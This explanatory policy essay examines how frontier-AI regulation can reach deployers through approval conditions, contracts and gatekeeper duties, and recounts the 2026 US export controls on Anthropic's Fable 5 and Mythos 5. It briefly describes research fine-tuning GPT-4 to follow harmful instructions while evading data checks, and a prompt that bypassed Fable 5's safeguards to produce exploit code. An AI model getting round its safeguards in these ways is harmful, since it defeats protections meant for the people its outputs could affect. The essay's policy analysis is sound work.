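# Binding companies that build on frontier AI models through approval conditions and contracts

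## Who builds on a frontier model, and why might a licence for its developer miss them?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models in use. Few companies can afford to train one. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, put the number in the United States at five to ten. Many more companies rent access to another company's model, add their own software and data, and sell the result as a legal research tool, a tutoring app or a customer-service line. The company that trains the model is its developer, the company that builds a product on it is a deployer, and whoever uses the product is the end user. Deployers multiplied quickly once developers began to rent out their models. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, report that the number of organisations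 using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service alone grew from over 1,000 in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of that year.

Governments that want to make frontier AI safer tend to start with the developers, who are few and rich and can change the model itself. One option is to require a developer to obtain a licence or approval before it releases a model. But either one binds only the company that holds it, and deployers, the companies that build on the model, hold neither. Where a deployer's decisions can turn an acceptable model into a dangerous product, the regulator needs a way to reach a company it has never dealt with.

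### From the developer to the end user

A hypothetical security firm buys access to a frontier model through a cloud platform and uses it to build an agent, which is software in which the model plans and carries out a series of steps using tools. The agent searches clients' computer systems for security flaws so that the clients can fix them. The firm has not trained a model or applied for a licence.

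The firm could have opened an account with the developer and sent its requests through the developer's API, the interface that lets a customer's software use a model running on someone else's servers. It would then have had one contract, and every request would have passed through the developer's own machines. Instead, it went to a reseller, as many businesses do when they already rent computing from one, and this makes the contracts harder to follow.

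Amazon Web Services (AWS) is one such reseller. Its Bedrock service offers models from many developers, and AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* lists the seller of each. Anthropic sells its own Claude models there, so a firm that picks Claude has one contract with Anthropic, on Anthropic's commercial terms, and another with AWS, which runs the account and collects the money. If the firm picks a Qwen model, which the Chinese company Alibaba developed, AWS is the seller and Alibaba's licence applies as an additional term. The deployer's choice of model can therefore determine whether it has a direct agreement with the developer. The developer and the reseller also have a contract with each other, which neither publishes.

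The firm's clients sign with the firm and need no agreement with AWS or Anthropic. Most will never see either company's terms. AWS deals with these end users through the firm. Its customer agreement of June 2026 makes the firm responsible for whatever its end users do with the service and requires it to immediately suspend any end user it knows is in violation. AWS owes those end users no support or services unless a separate agreement requires it to provide them.

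A contract with a customer does not always let a developer see how the customer uses its model. AWS's *Data protection* explains that a developer delivers its model to AWS, which copies it into accounts that only AWS operates, so the developer has no access to customers' prompts, the model's answers or the logs. Anthropic could therefore have a contract with the security firm but no way to see what the firm did with Claude.

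For the newest models, this changed twice in 2026. In June, AWS's *Data retention* described a setting that let AWS keep customers' data and share it with the developer. Customers had to switch it on to use some models. By November, the page listed it as a legacy setting with no effect. For Claude Fable 5 and its two successors, AWS now keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days, and its own staff may review them, because Anthropic makes human review a condition of access. Anthropic does not receive the content. Yet Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, as of November, still give Anthropic the right to retain and review traffic from models it designates as "Covered Models", including traffic on cloud platforms. Both documents can be accurate, since a company may hold a right it does not use. But a customer who read only Anthropic's terms would expect Anthropic to review traffic that, according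 to AWS, Anthropic does not receive.

Monitoring also varies by model. For most of OpenAI's models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only traffic flagged by an automatic classifier, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. It keeps no traffic for Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. Some large customers have an exemption even for the Fable models until 31 December 2026.

If a reviewer at AWS does open the security firm's traffic, they will see an agent probing a server for weaknesses. The traffic looks much the same whether the client owns the server or wants to break into it, and the owner's signed permission, which would settle the matter, is in the firm's files. AWS can ask the firm about its use of the service and suspend the firm if it does not reply. Anthropic also asks for a one-time usage form before a customer first runs its models on Bedrock, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock simplifies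 access with automatic enablement of serverless foundation models* (2025). Both measures depend on what the firm chooses to disclose, and it is the only company in the chain that knows its clients.

### What the security firm decides for itself

Some deployers run a model unchanged, as when a company puts it behind a chat window with its own logo. Others modify it. The obvious way is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller set of examples and changes its internal parameters, or weights. Williams and colleagues include other kinds of modification too. They define a "downstream developer" as anyone who fine-tunes another company's model or alters it from the outside by teaching it to use tools, steering it with prompts or "scaffolding" it. Scaffolding means writing programs that organise the model's reasoning and pass information between several copies of it. By this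 definition, the security firm has modified its model even though it hasn't changed the weights.

The wide line makes sense because a developer's test of the bare model can understate what a customer will get out of it. Williams and colleagues rely on work by Davidson and colleagues, who measured the gain from additions to a model by estimating how much extra training would have matched it. Most of the techniques improved benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and many by more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training bill. These figures date from 2023 and concern benchmarks, so they don't measure how much a security agent would gain in 2026.

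Modification can also weaken a developer's safeguards, sometimes by accident. Qi and colleagues, whom Williams and colleagues cite, found that fine-tuning on harmless and widely used data can erode a model's safety training. Halawi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4 through its API to act on harmful instructions, and evaded the training-data checks that should have caught them. However, Williams and colleagues admit that verified cases of real harm from downstream modification are "surprisingly scarce". They suspect this is because causation is hard to prove and the press reports misuse without asking whether anyone had altered the model. They may be right, but the case for regulating deployers still rests more on laboratory results than on documented harm.

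For the security firm, four decisions matter most.

The firm decides which tools the agent gets. An agent that can only read source code will at worst produce a bad report, but one that can send traffic to live machines and run attack code can take down a hospital's booking system or enter somebody else's network. The firm also writes the agent's standing instructions, which set the addresses that are off limits and whether the agent stops when it finds a flaw or goes on to prove the flaw by exploiting it. The firm chooses how to screen clients, too. It might ask every client to prove ownership of the systems it wants tested, or it might require only a credit card and a list of addresses. Finally, the firm decides how a person oversees the work. That person might approve each intrusive step before the agent takes it, or might only glance over the finished report.

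A licence for the developer covers the model as the developer trained, tested and released it, so it does not directly cover any of these decisions. Some protection still carries over to the firm. If the developer has trained the model to refuse to write working attack code, the firm's agent starts out with the same refusal. A regulator could also require the developer to test its model with a typical set of tools attached. But no developer can foresee every combination that its customers will build, as Williams and colleagues point out. The client list and the human reviewer are also not part of the model.

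Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the risks of current systems come increasingly from the scaffolding and the computing power used to run the model, so a rule that applies to models above some amount of training compute has the wrong target. They would instead regulate large developers as companies, using a trigger such as annual spending on AI research. That would bring more of a developer's conduct under supervision, but it still wouldn't cover the security firm, because a firm that rents its model spends far too little on research to reach the threshold.

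### Licence, approval, condition and privity

A regulatory licence is a public authority's permission for a named company to do something that the law otherwise forbids. An approval is permission for a particular thing, such as a model or a version of it. For example, a driver needs a licence and a new type of car needs an approval. Software companies also use "licence" for the private permission that an owner gives to users of its code or model weights, as Alibaba does with Qwen. An approval condition is a requirement that the regulator attaches to permission to release or supply a model, for instance that the developer report serious incidents. A developer that breaks the condition risks losing its permission.

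As of December 2026, permission of this sort is uncommon for AI models. China has come closest to a standing regime. Its Interim Measures of 2023 require a security assessment and a filing for generative AI services that could influence public opinion. In the United States, the government controlled who could use some new models in 2026. The EU AI Act is in force and places duties on developers of general-purpose models, but it does not require them to obtain a licence before release. US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a general licence for developers of advanced models in 2023, in a framework that was not itself a bill. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to have safety plans, a less demanding requirement than obtaining permission.

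Privity is the rule that a contract normally gives rights to, and puts duties on, only its parties. A regulator that had dictated every word of the security firm's contract with Anthropic would still not be a party to it, and so normally could not sue on it. Anthropic, in turn, has no contract with the firm's clients. If a client misuses the agent, Anthropic can cut off the firm, but it cannot sue the client for breaching terms the client never accepted.

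Drafting can get round part of the rule. When Microsoft sells xAI's Grok models through its Foundry platform, the customer's contract is with Microsoft, but the terms name xAI as an intended third-party beneficiary with the right to enforce its acceptable-use policy, a list of prohibited and restricted uses. Meta and the image-model company Black Forest Labs have the same standing for their models. A clause like this can give an outsider a right but cannot impose a duty on one. To bind an outsider, somebody in the chain has to get its signature, and a flow-down clause obliges a customer to do so. The terms for Black Forest Labs' models, for example, require any customer that builds an application on them to bind its own end users to an enforceable agreement that protects Black Forest Labs at least as well.

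### Four routes to the firm

A safety obligation can travel from a government or a developer to the security firm in four ways.

1. **A condition on whom the developer may serve.** The regulator permits release only to customers whose identity and purpose the developer or reseller has checked. The firm either passes the check or gets no model. This route suits the problem of the dishonest buyer. It does little about an honest firm that gives its agent too many tools.

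2. **A condition on what the developer's contracts must say.** The regulator might require every customer contract, including those that resellers sign, to demand human approval before an agent exploits a flaw. The firm then owes that duty to the developer or the reseller. The regulator can act against a developer that left the term out, or that never enforced it if the condition extends so far, but because of privity it has no contract claim against the firm.

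3. **Terms that the developer chooses for itself.** These already exist. Under the terms that AWS reproduces for Claude, a customer must cooperate with reasonable requests to verify who it is and how it uses the service, and Anthropic may suspend it if the customer or one of its users breaks the usage policy. Anthropic can also rewrite these terms on 30 days' notice. No public authority has to agree to the change, and none can insist that Anthropic act on a breach.

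4. **A statute that binds the firm.** Here the regulator needs no intermediary. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, describes such a law: Article 26 of the Act requires businesses that use high-risk AI systems to arrange human oversight, monitor performance and keep logs for at least six months, although the EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 at the earliest. The price of this route is the number of companies to supervise. Williams and colleagues warn that they range from individuals to multinationals, and that the burden of compliance tends to weigh most on the small ones.

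Article 3(4) of the EU AI Act defines a deployer as someone who uses an AI system under its own authority in a professional capacity. This is narrower than the sense of "deployer" that covers a business building on another company's model. A bank that runs the security firm's agent on its own network is a deployer under the Act. The firm that built the agent and sold it to the bank is the provider of an AI system, so its obligations are those the Act sets for providers, and the deployer obligations are the bank's.

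## How can a condition on a model's approval reach companies that hold no licence?

A regulator with no power over the security firm can still change what the firm can buy. The developer needs permission to supply its model, so the regulator can make that permission depend on how the developer deals with its customers.

Suppose a law forbids anyone to supply a frontier model without approval and lets the regulator attach conditions about customers. (If the law gives no such power, the developer can challenge the condition in court.) The regulator approves a model on the condition that any firm using it for security testing must make clients prove they own the systems under test. The condition reaches the security firm in five steps:

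1. The regulator orders the developer to comply. The firm receives no order.
2. The developer adds the requirement to its customer terms and has its resellers add it to theirs.
3. The firm accepts the new terms or loses access to the model.
4. The developer or the reseller checks whether the firm complies, and restricts or suspends it if it does not.
5. The regulator checks the developer, and can fine it or withdraw the approval if it left the term out or ignored breaches.

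If the firm never asks its clients for proof, the regulator can still punish only the developer. The firm risks losing access to the model and perhaps paying the developer damages. That is a severe threat to a company whose only product runs on that model, but a mild one to a company that can quickly switch to a rival's.

### What the developer has to see and do

The simplest condition limits who may buy access to a model. The US government controlled access in this way in 2026 for Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. To comply, a developer has to know who each customer is, who owns it and what it plans to do, and be able to refuse it. Williams and colleagues give the example of banning supply to anyone who has already modified a model in breach of their obligations. They note that this would require a central register. Without one, a firm expelled by one developer could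 sign up with another the next day. Checks made at sign-up also go out of date, since the security firm might pass in March and have very different clients by June.

Under staged access, the developer first opens the model to a small group, or holds back its riskier functions until later. The developer must be able to switch functions on and off for each account and collect enough evidence from early users to justify the next stage. A limit on fine-tuning could work similarly. Williams and colleagues suggest that a developer might have to block fine-tuning that uses more than, say, 10% of the computing power that trained the original model, or run extra checks before allowing it. But early users under staged access tend to be the most trusted ones, so six months without incident among fifty vetted banks would be weak evidence of how safely ten thousand unvetted customers would use the model.

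A condition on contract terms needs the least engineering. The developer must know which contracts cover its model, including those its resellers sign, and be able to amend them. The regulator can check most of this by reading the standard contract. But the developer often can't see whether a customer keeps its promises. For example, if the contract requires a person to approve each attack before the agent runs it, the developer sees only the agent's requests to the model, which may look the same whether or not anyone approved the attack. The contract must therefore also require the customer to keep records and let the developer or an auditor inspect them.

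Monitoring requires access to the traffic, and on Amazon's Bedrock service that traffic stays with AWS. To impose a monitoring condition on Anthropic, a regulator would have to make it renegotiate its contract with AWS or accept AWS's reviewers as a substitute. Williams and colleagues describe a developer that watches for fine-tuning on data about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, and then reports the customer to the regulator, revokes its access, or both. They also worry that such duties could encourage widespread surveillance, particularly if developers have to store chat logs for long periods. The security firm's clients would have a specific reason to object, because those logs would list the unrepaired flaws in their systems.

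Finally, the regulator can require the developer to cut off customers who break the rules. The developer has to link the misuse to an account, disable it and stop the same people from returning under another company name. If a reseller runs the account, its contract with the developer must settle which of them acts and how fast. Suspending the security firm because of one dishonest client would leave its honest clients without testing, so a well-drafted condition would let the developer first demand that the firm drop that client. None of this works once a developer has published a model's weights, since anyone with a copy can run the model without an account.

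### The theory of gatekeepers

Legal scholars call a company in the developer's position a gatekeeper. Reinier Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986) is the standard account. A gatekeeper can prevent someone else's misconduct by refusing to cooperate with it, as an accountant does by declining to sign false accounts. Gatekeeper liability punishes gatekeepers that cooperate when they should have refused.

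Kraakman thought the strategy worth using only under certain conditions. One is that practicable penalties on the wrongdoers themselves do not deter serious misconduct. They do not deter a criminal who rents a model under a false name, or a small company whose mistake could cause far more damage than it could pay for. But a direct fine would probably deter an established security firm with assets and a reputation.

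Another condition is that gatekeepers do not have enough reason of their own to refuse. Developers have some reason, since a customer's attack on a hospital would embarrass the company whose model made it possible, but they also collect the customer's fees, and strangers bear most of the harm.

The gatekeeper must also be able to stop the misconduct reliably, whatever alternatives the wrongdoer has. There are few frontier developers, which helps because a regulator could impose the same condition on all those in its jurisdiction. But it could not bind foreign developers that serve customers from abroad, or control the use of models that anyone can download. Refusing a company access therefore achieves more the further the best unrestricted model lags behind the restricted ones.

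Last, the law must be able to induce gatekeepers to detect misconduct at a reasonable cost. The cost to a developer depends on the duty. Checking a company's registration is cheap, but finding out whether the company's clients own the servers they want tested is expensive.

Kraakman's typical gatekeepers were outside professionals such as accountants and lawyers. Rory Van Loo, another legal scholar, argued in *The New Gatekeepers* (2020) that US regulators had since given the same job to some of the world's largest companies. Facebook had to monitor the privacy safeguards of app developers, and banks had to audit the call centres they hired. Regulators required these companies to write a right to inspect into their contracts and to act against violators. Facebook's relationship with its app developers closely resembles a frontier developer's relationship with its deployers.

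Van Loo saw this as a promising tool for regulators short of staff, but he warned that a badly designed scheme would give private companies a great deal of unaccountable power. With frontier models, the danger is greatest where the developer competes with its customers. A developer that sells its own security agent would have a commercial reason to find fault with the security firm, so the firm would need some way to appeal.

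### What a developer gains by looking away

Whether a developer enforces a condition depends partly on money, as an example with invented numbers can show. A customer brings the developer $20 million in profit. The developer learns that the customer is breaking the terms, and the penalty for tolerating the breach is $100 million. If the developer cares only about money, it will keep the customer whenever

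profit from the customer > chance of detection × penalty.

If the regulator has a 10% chance of finding out, the expected penalty is $10 million, and a developer that keeps the customer comes out $10 million ahead on average. If the chance rises to 25%, the expected penalty is $25 million, and keeping the customer loses $5 million on average. The developer breaks even at 20%. A regulator that detects only 10% of tolerated breaches would need a penalty above $200 million to make keeping the customer unprofitable. Spot checks, protection for whistleblowers and compulsory incident reports can therefore deter developers as much as a much larger fine.

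The example assumes that the developer knows about the breach. If it only suspects one and puts the odds at 50%, the expected penalty at 25% detection falls to $12.5 million, and the developer keeps the customer. It would drop the customer only if it were more than 80% sure of a breach, and it can avoid becoming that sure by not investigating. A penalty that applies only to known breaches therefore gives the developer a reason not to investigate, so the condition also has to punish failure to investigate.

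Williams and colleagues mention that a contract could make the customer liable for fines that the developer has to pay. If the developer could recover $60 million of the $100 million, its expected loss at 25% detection would be only $10 million, and it would keep the customer after all. But the customer, which controls the agent, would now have $60 million at stake. The clause helps if the customer can pay. If it can't, the clause does harm, because a developer that counts on the indemnity will be too tolerant.

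These sums leave out harm to reputation and the possible loss of the approval, which could cost a developer far more than $100 million. But withdrawing an approval would also take the model away from every law firm, hospital and school that relies on it. A developer may reasonably doubt that a regulator would do that because of one customer.

### Results or reasonable effort?

A regulator could make the developer pay whenever a customer causes a prohibited harm, however careful the developer was. The regulator would then not have to judge the quality of the developer's checks, and the developer would have a reason to invent better ones. But this would also drive out honest customers. Suppose a small customer would bring the developer $1 million in profit, and the developer cannot reduce the 5% chance that this customer will break the rules. If a violation has a 25% chance of being detected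 and the penalty is $100 million, the expected penalty is $1.25 million, so the developer turns the customer away. It would still serve a customer that posed the same risk but brought in $20 million.

The alternative is to punish the developer only if it failed to take reasonable care. Careful developers could then serve small customers with less risk of punishment, but someone has to decide what care is reasonable. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill with such a standard. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the commerce secretary could ask developers for proof of reasonable steps to prevent harm and send government auditors to test their products. Reuters could not determine what would count as "reasonable".

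The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, combines the two approaches but applies them to auditors instead of developers. The largest developers would have to hire a government-licensed organisation to assess how well they control catastrophic risk. That organisation would lose its licence if models it had verified proved inadequately safe, unless it could show that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. A similar rule for developers would hold them responsible for a customer's breach unless they had found the breach, reported it and done what they could to stop it.

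A stricter standard suits the tasks that a developer fully controls, such as including the required term in every contract and cutting off a confirmed violator's access within a day. A developer has no good excuse for failing at these. The same standard would not suit detection, because nobody knows how to catch every violation. Customers lie, and researchers have already evaded the checks on OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

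### Giving others the right to enforce the contract

Even a diligent developer may prefer not to sue a good customer, and the doctrine of privity normally prevents anyone outside the contract from enforcing it. An approval condition could address this by requiring every customer contract to give the regulator, or people harmed by a breach, the kind of enforcement right that Microsoft's terms give xAI.

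European data-protection law already works this way. A company that sends personal data out of the EU often relies on standard contractual clauses, a text that the European Commission adopted in its current form in 2021. The exporter and the foreign recipient sign the clauses, and the people whose data they transfer can enforce most of them against either company without having signed. The recipient agrees to submit to the jurisdiction of a European data-protection authority, answer its questions, accept its audits and comply with its measures. If the recipient passes the data to a subcontractor, it must bind the subcontractor to substantially the same duties, which the individuals can also enforce. The parties must choose a governing law that recognises such rights.

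The same structure would let a hospital sue the security firm if the firm's agent took down the hospital's booking system in an attack that nobody had approved. The hospital would rely on the firm's promise to have a person approve each attack, and would not have to prove that the firm had been careless more generally. The regulator could demand the firm's approval records and seek a court order to make the firm keep its promise.

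The hospital can use such a right only after discovering that the promise exists and which firm made it. The regulator has usually lost no money, so damages would be of little use to it, and the contract would have to provide for orders or fixed payments instead. The developer and the firm must also be unable to delete the clause later. These rights are attractive mainly because a regulator with broad power to set conditions could introduce them without new legislation. If the legislature has to act anyway, binding the firm directly would be simpler.

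### Three options for lawmakers

Williams and colleagues compare regulation through the developer with two alternatives. They write mainly about the EU and the UK, and they cover only firms that modify a model, as the security firm does.

Regulating through the developer keeps the number of supervised companies small. Many developers already say that they monitor customers, limit fine-tuning and prohibit attempts to remove safeguards, and a legal duty would extend these precautions to developers that don't take them. But if a developer's controls fail, the regulator may be unable to act against the customer. Developers might also respond by banning all modifications, which would protect them from liability and increase their market power. And a developer could avoid restrictions on its own conduct by having a separate subsidiary do the prohibited fine-tuning, unless the law makes whoever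 has economic control responsible.

If the regulator oversees modifying firms directly, it can intervene without relying on the developer. Honest firms learn what it expects of them, and even a simple registration duty would let it see who is modifying which models. But it would have many firms to supervise, and some start-ups might leave the market or ignore the rules in the hope that nobody would check. Some firms would also be unable to comply. A company that reaches a model only through an API may not notice that its fine-tuning has weakened a safeguard, and may have no way to repair it.

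The remaining option is to avoid new regulation and either clarify tort law, which makes people pay for harm they carelessly cause, or publish voluntary guidance. Tort law can deal with dangers that no regulator foresaw, and it imposes no liability until harm occurs. However, victims may struggle to prove who was careless and whether the carelessness caused their loss. Guidance is quick to issue, lets a government try out rules before making them compulsory, and can influence what courts regard as reasonable care. But many small firms may never adopt it.

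Williams and colleagues want governments to combine all three approaches by issuing guidance now, covering customers' modifications in any law that regulates developers, and preparing direct duties for the few firms that could still raise risk to an unacceptable level. This is broadly sensible, but the case for delaying direct regulation of those firms depends on how well developers police their customers, and the paper offers little evidence on that.

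### What the 2026 federal proposals would do

As of December 2026, the United States has no federal licensing law for frontier models. Several proposals are before Congress, and most focus on developers.

The FRONTIER Act is the public text that has progressed furthest. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), Representative Jay Obernolte and five colleagues from both parties introduced it on 23 July as H.R. 9925, and the House referred it to two committees. It will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. The bill would require large developers to register, publish a safety framework and undergo annual audits, but not to get government approval for each model. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, co-sponsor Scott Franklin said the bill focuses on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models" and leaves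 start-ups alone.

A developer's obligations would still affect its customers. A large developer would have to comply with its own published framework or face penalties of up to $1 million a day. If it promised in that framework to screen buyers of a model with dangerous cyber capabilities, the government could penalise it for failing to do so. A developer that opened a new fine-tuning service might also have to publish another report on the model's risks.

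The bill's emergency powers go further. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a developer's use or supply of a model if that use or supply presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary could limit a restriction to particular persons, uses or channels of access, or to cases where specified safeguards are missing. For example, the secretary could stop a developer from supplying a model for offensive security work or through a particular reseller. This is very close to an approval condition on customers, although it would be temporary. A first order would last at most 45 days, and a final order 90 days unless the secretary renewed it on new findings.

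These orders would also bind anyone who knows of the order and acts "in concert or participation" with the developer in the restricted activity, wording that closely follows the federal rule on who must obey a court injunction. Each violation could cost up to $10 million a day, and a wilful one could lead to prison. An order would almost certainly bind a reseller that knowingly kept offering a suspended model. It is less clear whether it would bind the security firm, because the bill defines deployment as making a model available to others, and a firm that merely sends requests to the model is the one receiving access. An order would normally extend to fine-tuned versions, but a company running its own copy could argue that it was not acting together with the developer.

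The FRONTIER Act contains no equivalent for routine safety duties. If a licensed auditor hires a subcontractor, the bill would impose the auditor's obligations on the subcontractor by law, while keeping the auditor responsible for the result. But it has no such rule for companies that build on a developer's model, and leaves them largely to the states. The bill would prevent states from adding their own catastrophic-risk disclosure, audit and incident-reporting duties for developers, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) confirms that states could still regulate deployers and users.

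The Senate draft is harder to assess because nobody had published its text by mid-September, according to *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* reports that the draft would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, and companies to be able to challenge those decisions in federal court. The reported duties all fall on developers. Blocking a release would affect every customer at once, but it would not regulate how customers use a model that the government had allowed.

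Anthropic has circulated a draft AI safety bill. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, describes the bill's provisions on testing, reporting and outside evaluation for the largest developers. Only the Department of Commerce could seek to block a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. Baker Botts expects the bill to affect customers through their suppliers. It advises companies that depend on AI tools to discuss testing, security and incident reporting with their vendors now, because these duties are likely to shape future contracts.

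Two other bills would apply to deployers directly. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act would create grounds for suing both the operators and the developers of AI agents over hacking incidents. Under either bill, the security firm could be sued over what its agent did, whatever its contract with the developer said.

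## What happened when the US government decided who could use new models in 2026?

For part of the summer of 2026, the US government decided which customers could use the newest models, without waiting for Congress. It restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with a legal order and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 with a request. Companies that had built products on these models lost access or had to wait for it, although most had never dealt with the government about AI.

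### The executive order of 2 June

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which called for a voluntary framework for models with advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to help decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners.

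Under the order, the purpose of early access is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The order does not define "trusted partner", and it includes no process for a company to apply or to appeal against its exclusion. Under a standard closing clause, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government.

The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This means only that the section creates no licensing power, though officials and reporters have since described it as a ban on licensing. Another clause preserves the authority departments already have by law, and the Commerce Department used one of those authorities ten days later.

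### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share an underlying model, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic supplied it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. Fable 5 identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

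According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an administration official said the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg obtained a copy and reported in News Times (2026) that Anthropic had to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply. Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo.

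The directive did not apply to US citizens, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut out everyone, including its American customers. Its older models stayed available.

Business customers make this kind of check especially hard. Anthropic may know that a customer is incorporated in California but not who works there. If the customer's product also passes requests from its own users to the model, Anthropic would need to know those users' nationalities too. Although the directive named only Anthropic, within days the law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls on the nationality of AI users.

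The shutdown also affected organisations working on the models' safety. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access to the models while evaluating them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Cyber Security News (2026) reported that more than 100 cybersecurity researchers had publicly objected to the ban, saying it was hampering legitimate defensive work.

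### How using a model in California can count as an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports that could threaten national security. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations. These cover goods, software and "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item.

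Information can reach a foreigner without crossing a border, so the regulations contain a rule on "deemed exports". If a company in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there, the law treats this as an export to that person's country. For example, a chipmaker that shows controlled designs to an Indian engineer on a work visa in Texas has exported them to India under this rule. US citizens, permanent residents and companies incorporated in the United States are not foreign persons, but those companies' foreign employees are.

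BIS normally imposes new controls by publishing a rule. It can also send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice, effective immediately, that the company needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that BIS has often used such letters to stop chip companies from supplying particular buyers in China. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic was also an "is informed" letter, but it covered every foreign national in the world.

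Lutnick relied on two powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). One lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The firm thinks the models' reported offensive capabilities gave the government some factual basis for this concern. It also calls a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

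The hardest step for the government is to show that using a model amounts to exporting it. The model's weights are the clearest example of controlled technology, but they stay on the servers of Anthropic or its resellers, while customers only send prompts and receive answers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it.

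The government could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means asking the model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a patient engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility does not make object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why distillation should make a model's answers one.

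In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) is more sympathetic to the government and calls the legal framework plausible on its face. Some of a model's outputs might themselves be controlled technology, such as instructions for building or using tools for cyberattacks. This is probably the government's best argument, but it supports restricting dangerous answers, not contract summaries for lawyers. To justify cutting off all foreign users, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably separate dangerous answers from harmless ones. Lutnick's letter did not try to show this, and it restricted the models themselves without naming any particular outputs.

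### Who got access back, and on what terms

Lutnick partly reversed himself on 26 June. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) quotes his second letter, which allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations listed in an annex. The list had more than 100 organisations, including large companies and government agencies. The exemption also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Lutnick cited "significant progress" in talks with Anthropic and said appropriate safeguards were in place. The State of AI reported that he kept the power to change the list at any time and to require licences again.

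He did not mention Fable 5, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first while the version built for the public stayed offline. This order makes sense if the government was relying on the identity of the users, because officials could vet a hundred organisations in two weeks but could not vet everyone with a Fable account.

On 30 June, Lutnick lifted the controls on both models. Cyber Security News reports that he based this on Anthropic's commitments to look for and report security risks, to disclose malicious activity involving either model, and to work with the government on how it releases current and future models. The controls had applied to two models, but the last commitment also covered models that did not yet exist.

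Anthropic published its own list of commitments on the same day. It would give government evaluators earlier access to models that advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards around them. It would quickly notify officials of serious jailbreaks (techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards). It would also contribute staff and computing power to joint research and help develop a voluntary industry standard. Anthropic described these commitments as partly a continuation of existing work and partly its own proposals, so it's unclear how many the government had demanded.

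Customers more immediately noticed the effects of a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. Anthropic had trained it in consultation with the government. It blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic's system sent blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8 instead. The hypothetical security firm's agent would have worked differently in July than on 11 June, although nobody had changed the contract or asked the firm for its opinion. The classifier probably changed what deployers' products could do more than anything else the government and Anthropic agreed.

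Customers regained access to the models at different times. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, but Anthropic promised only to restore it on the cloud platforms of AWS, Google and Microsoft as quickly as possible. On 30 June, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government to extend access to Mythos 5 to more partners at home and abroad. The licence requirement had ended by then, so the government apparently still influenced who could use the model even though no legal order backed it.

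### The GPT-5.6 preview

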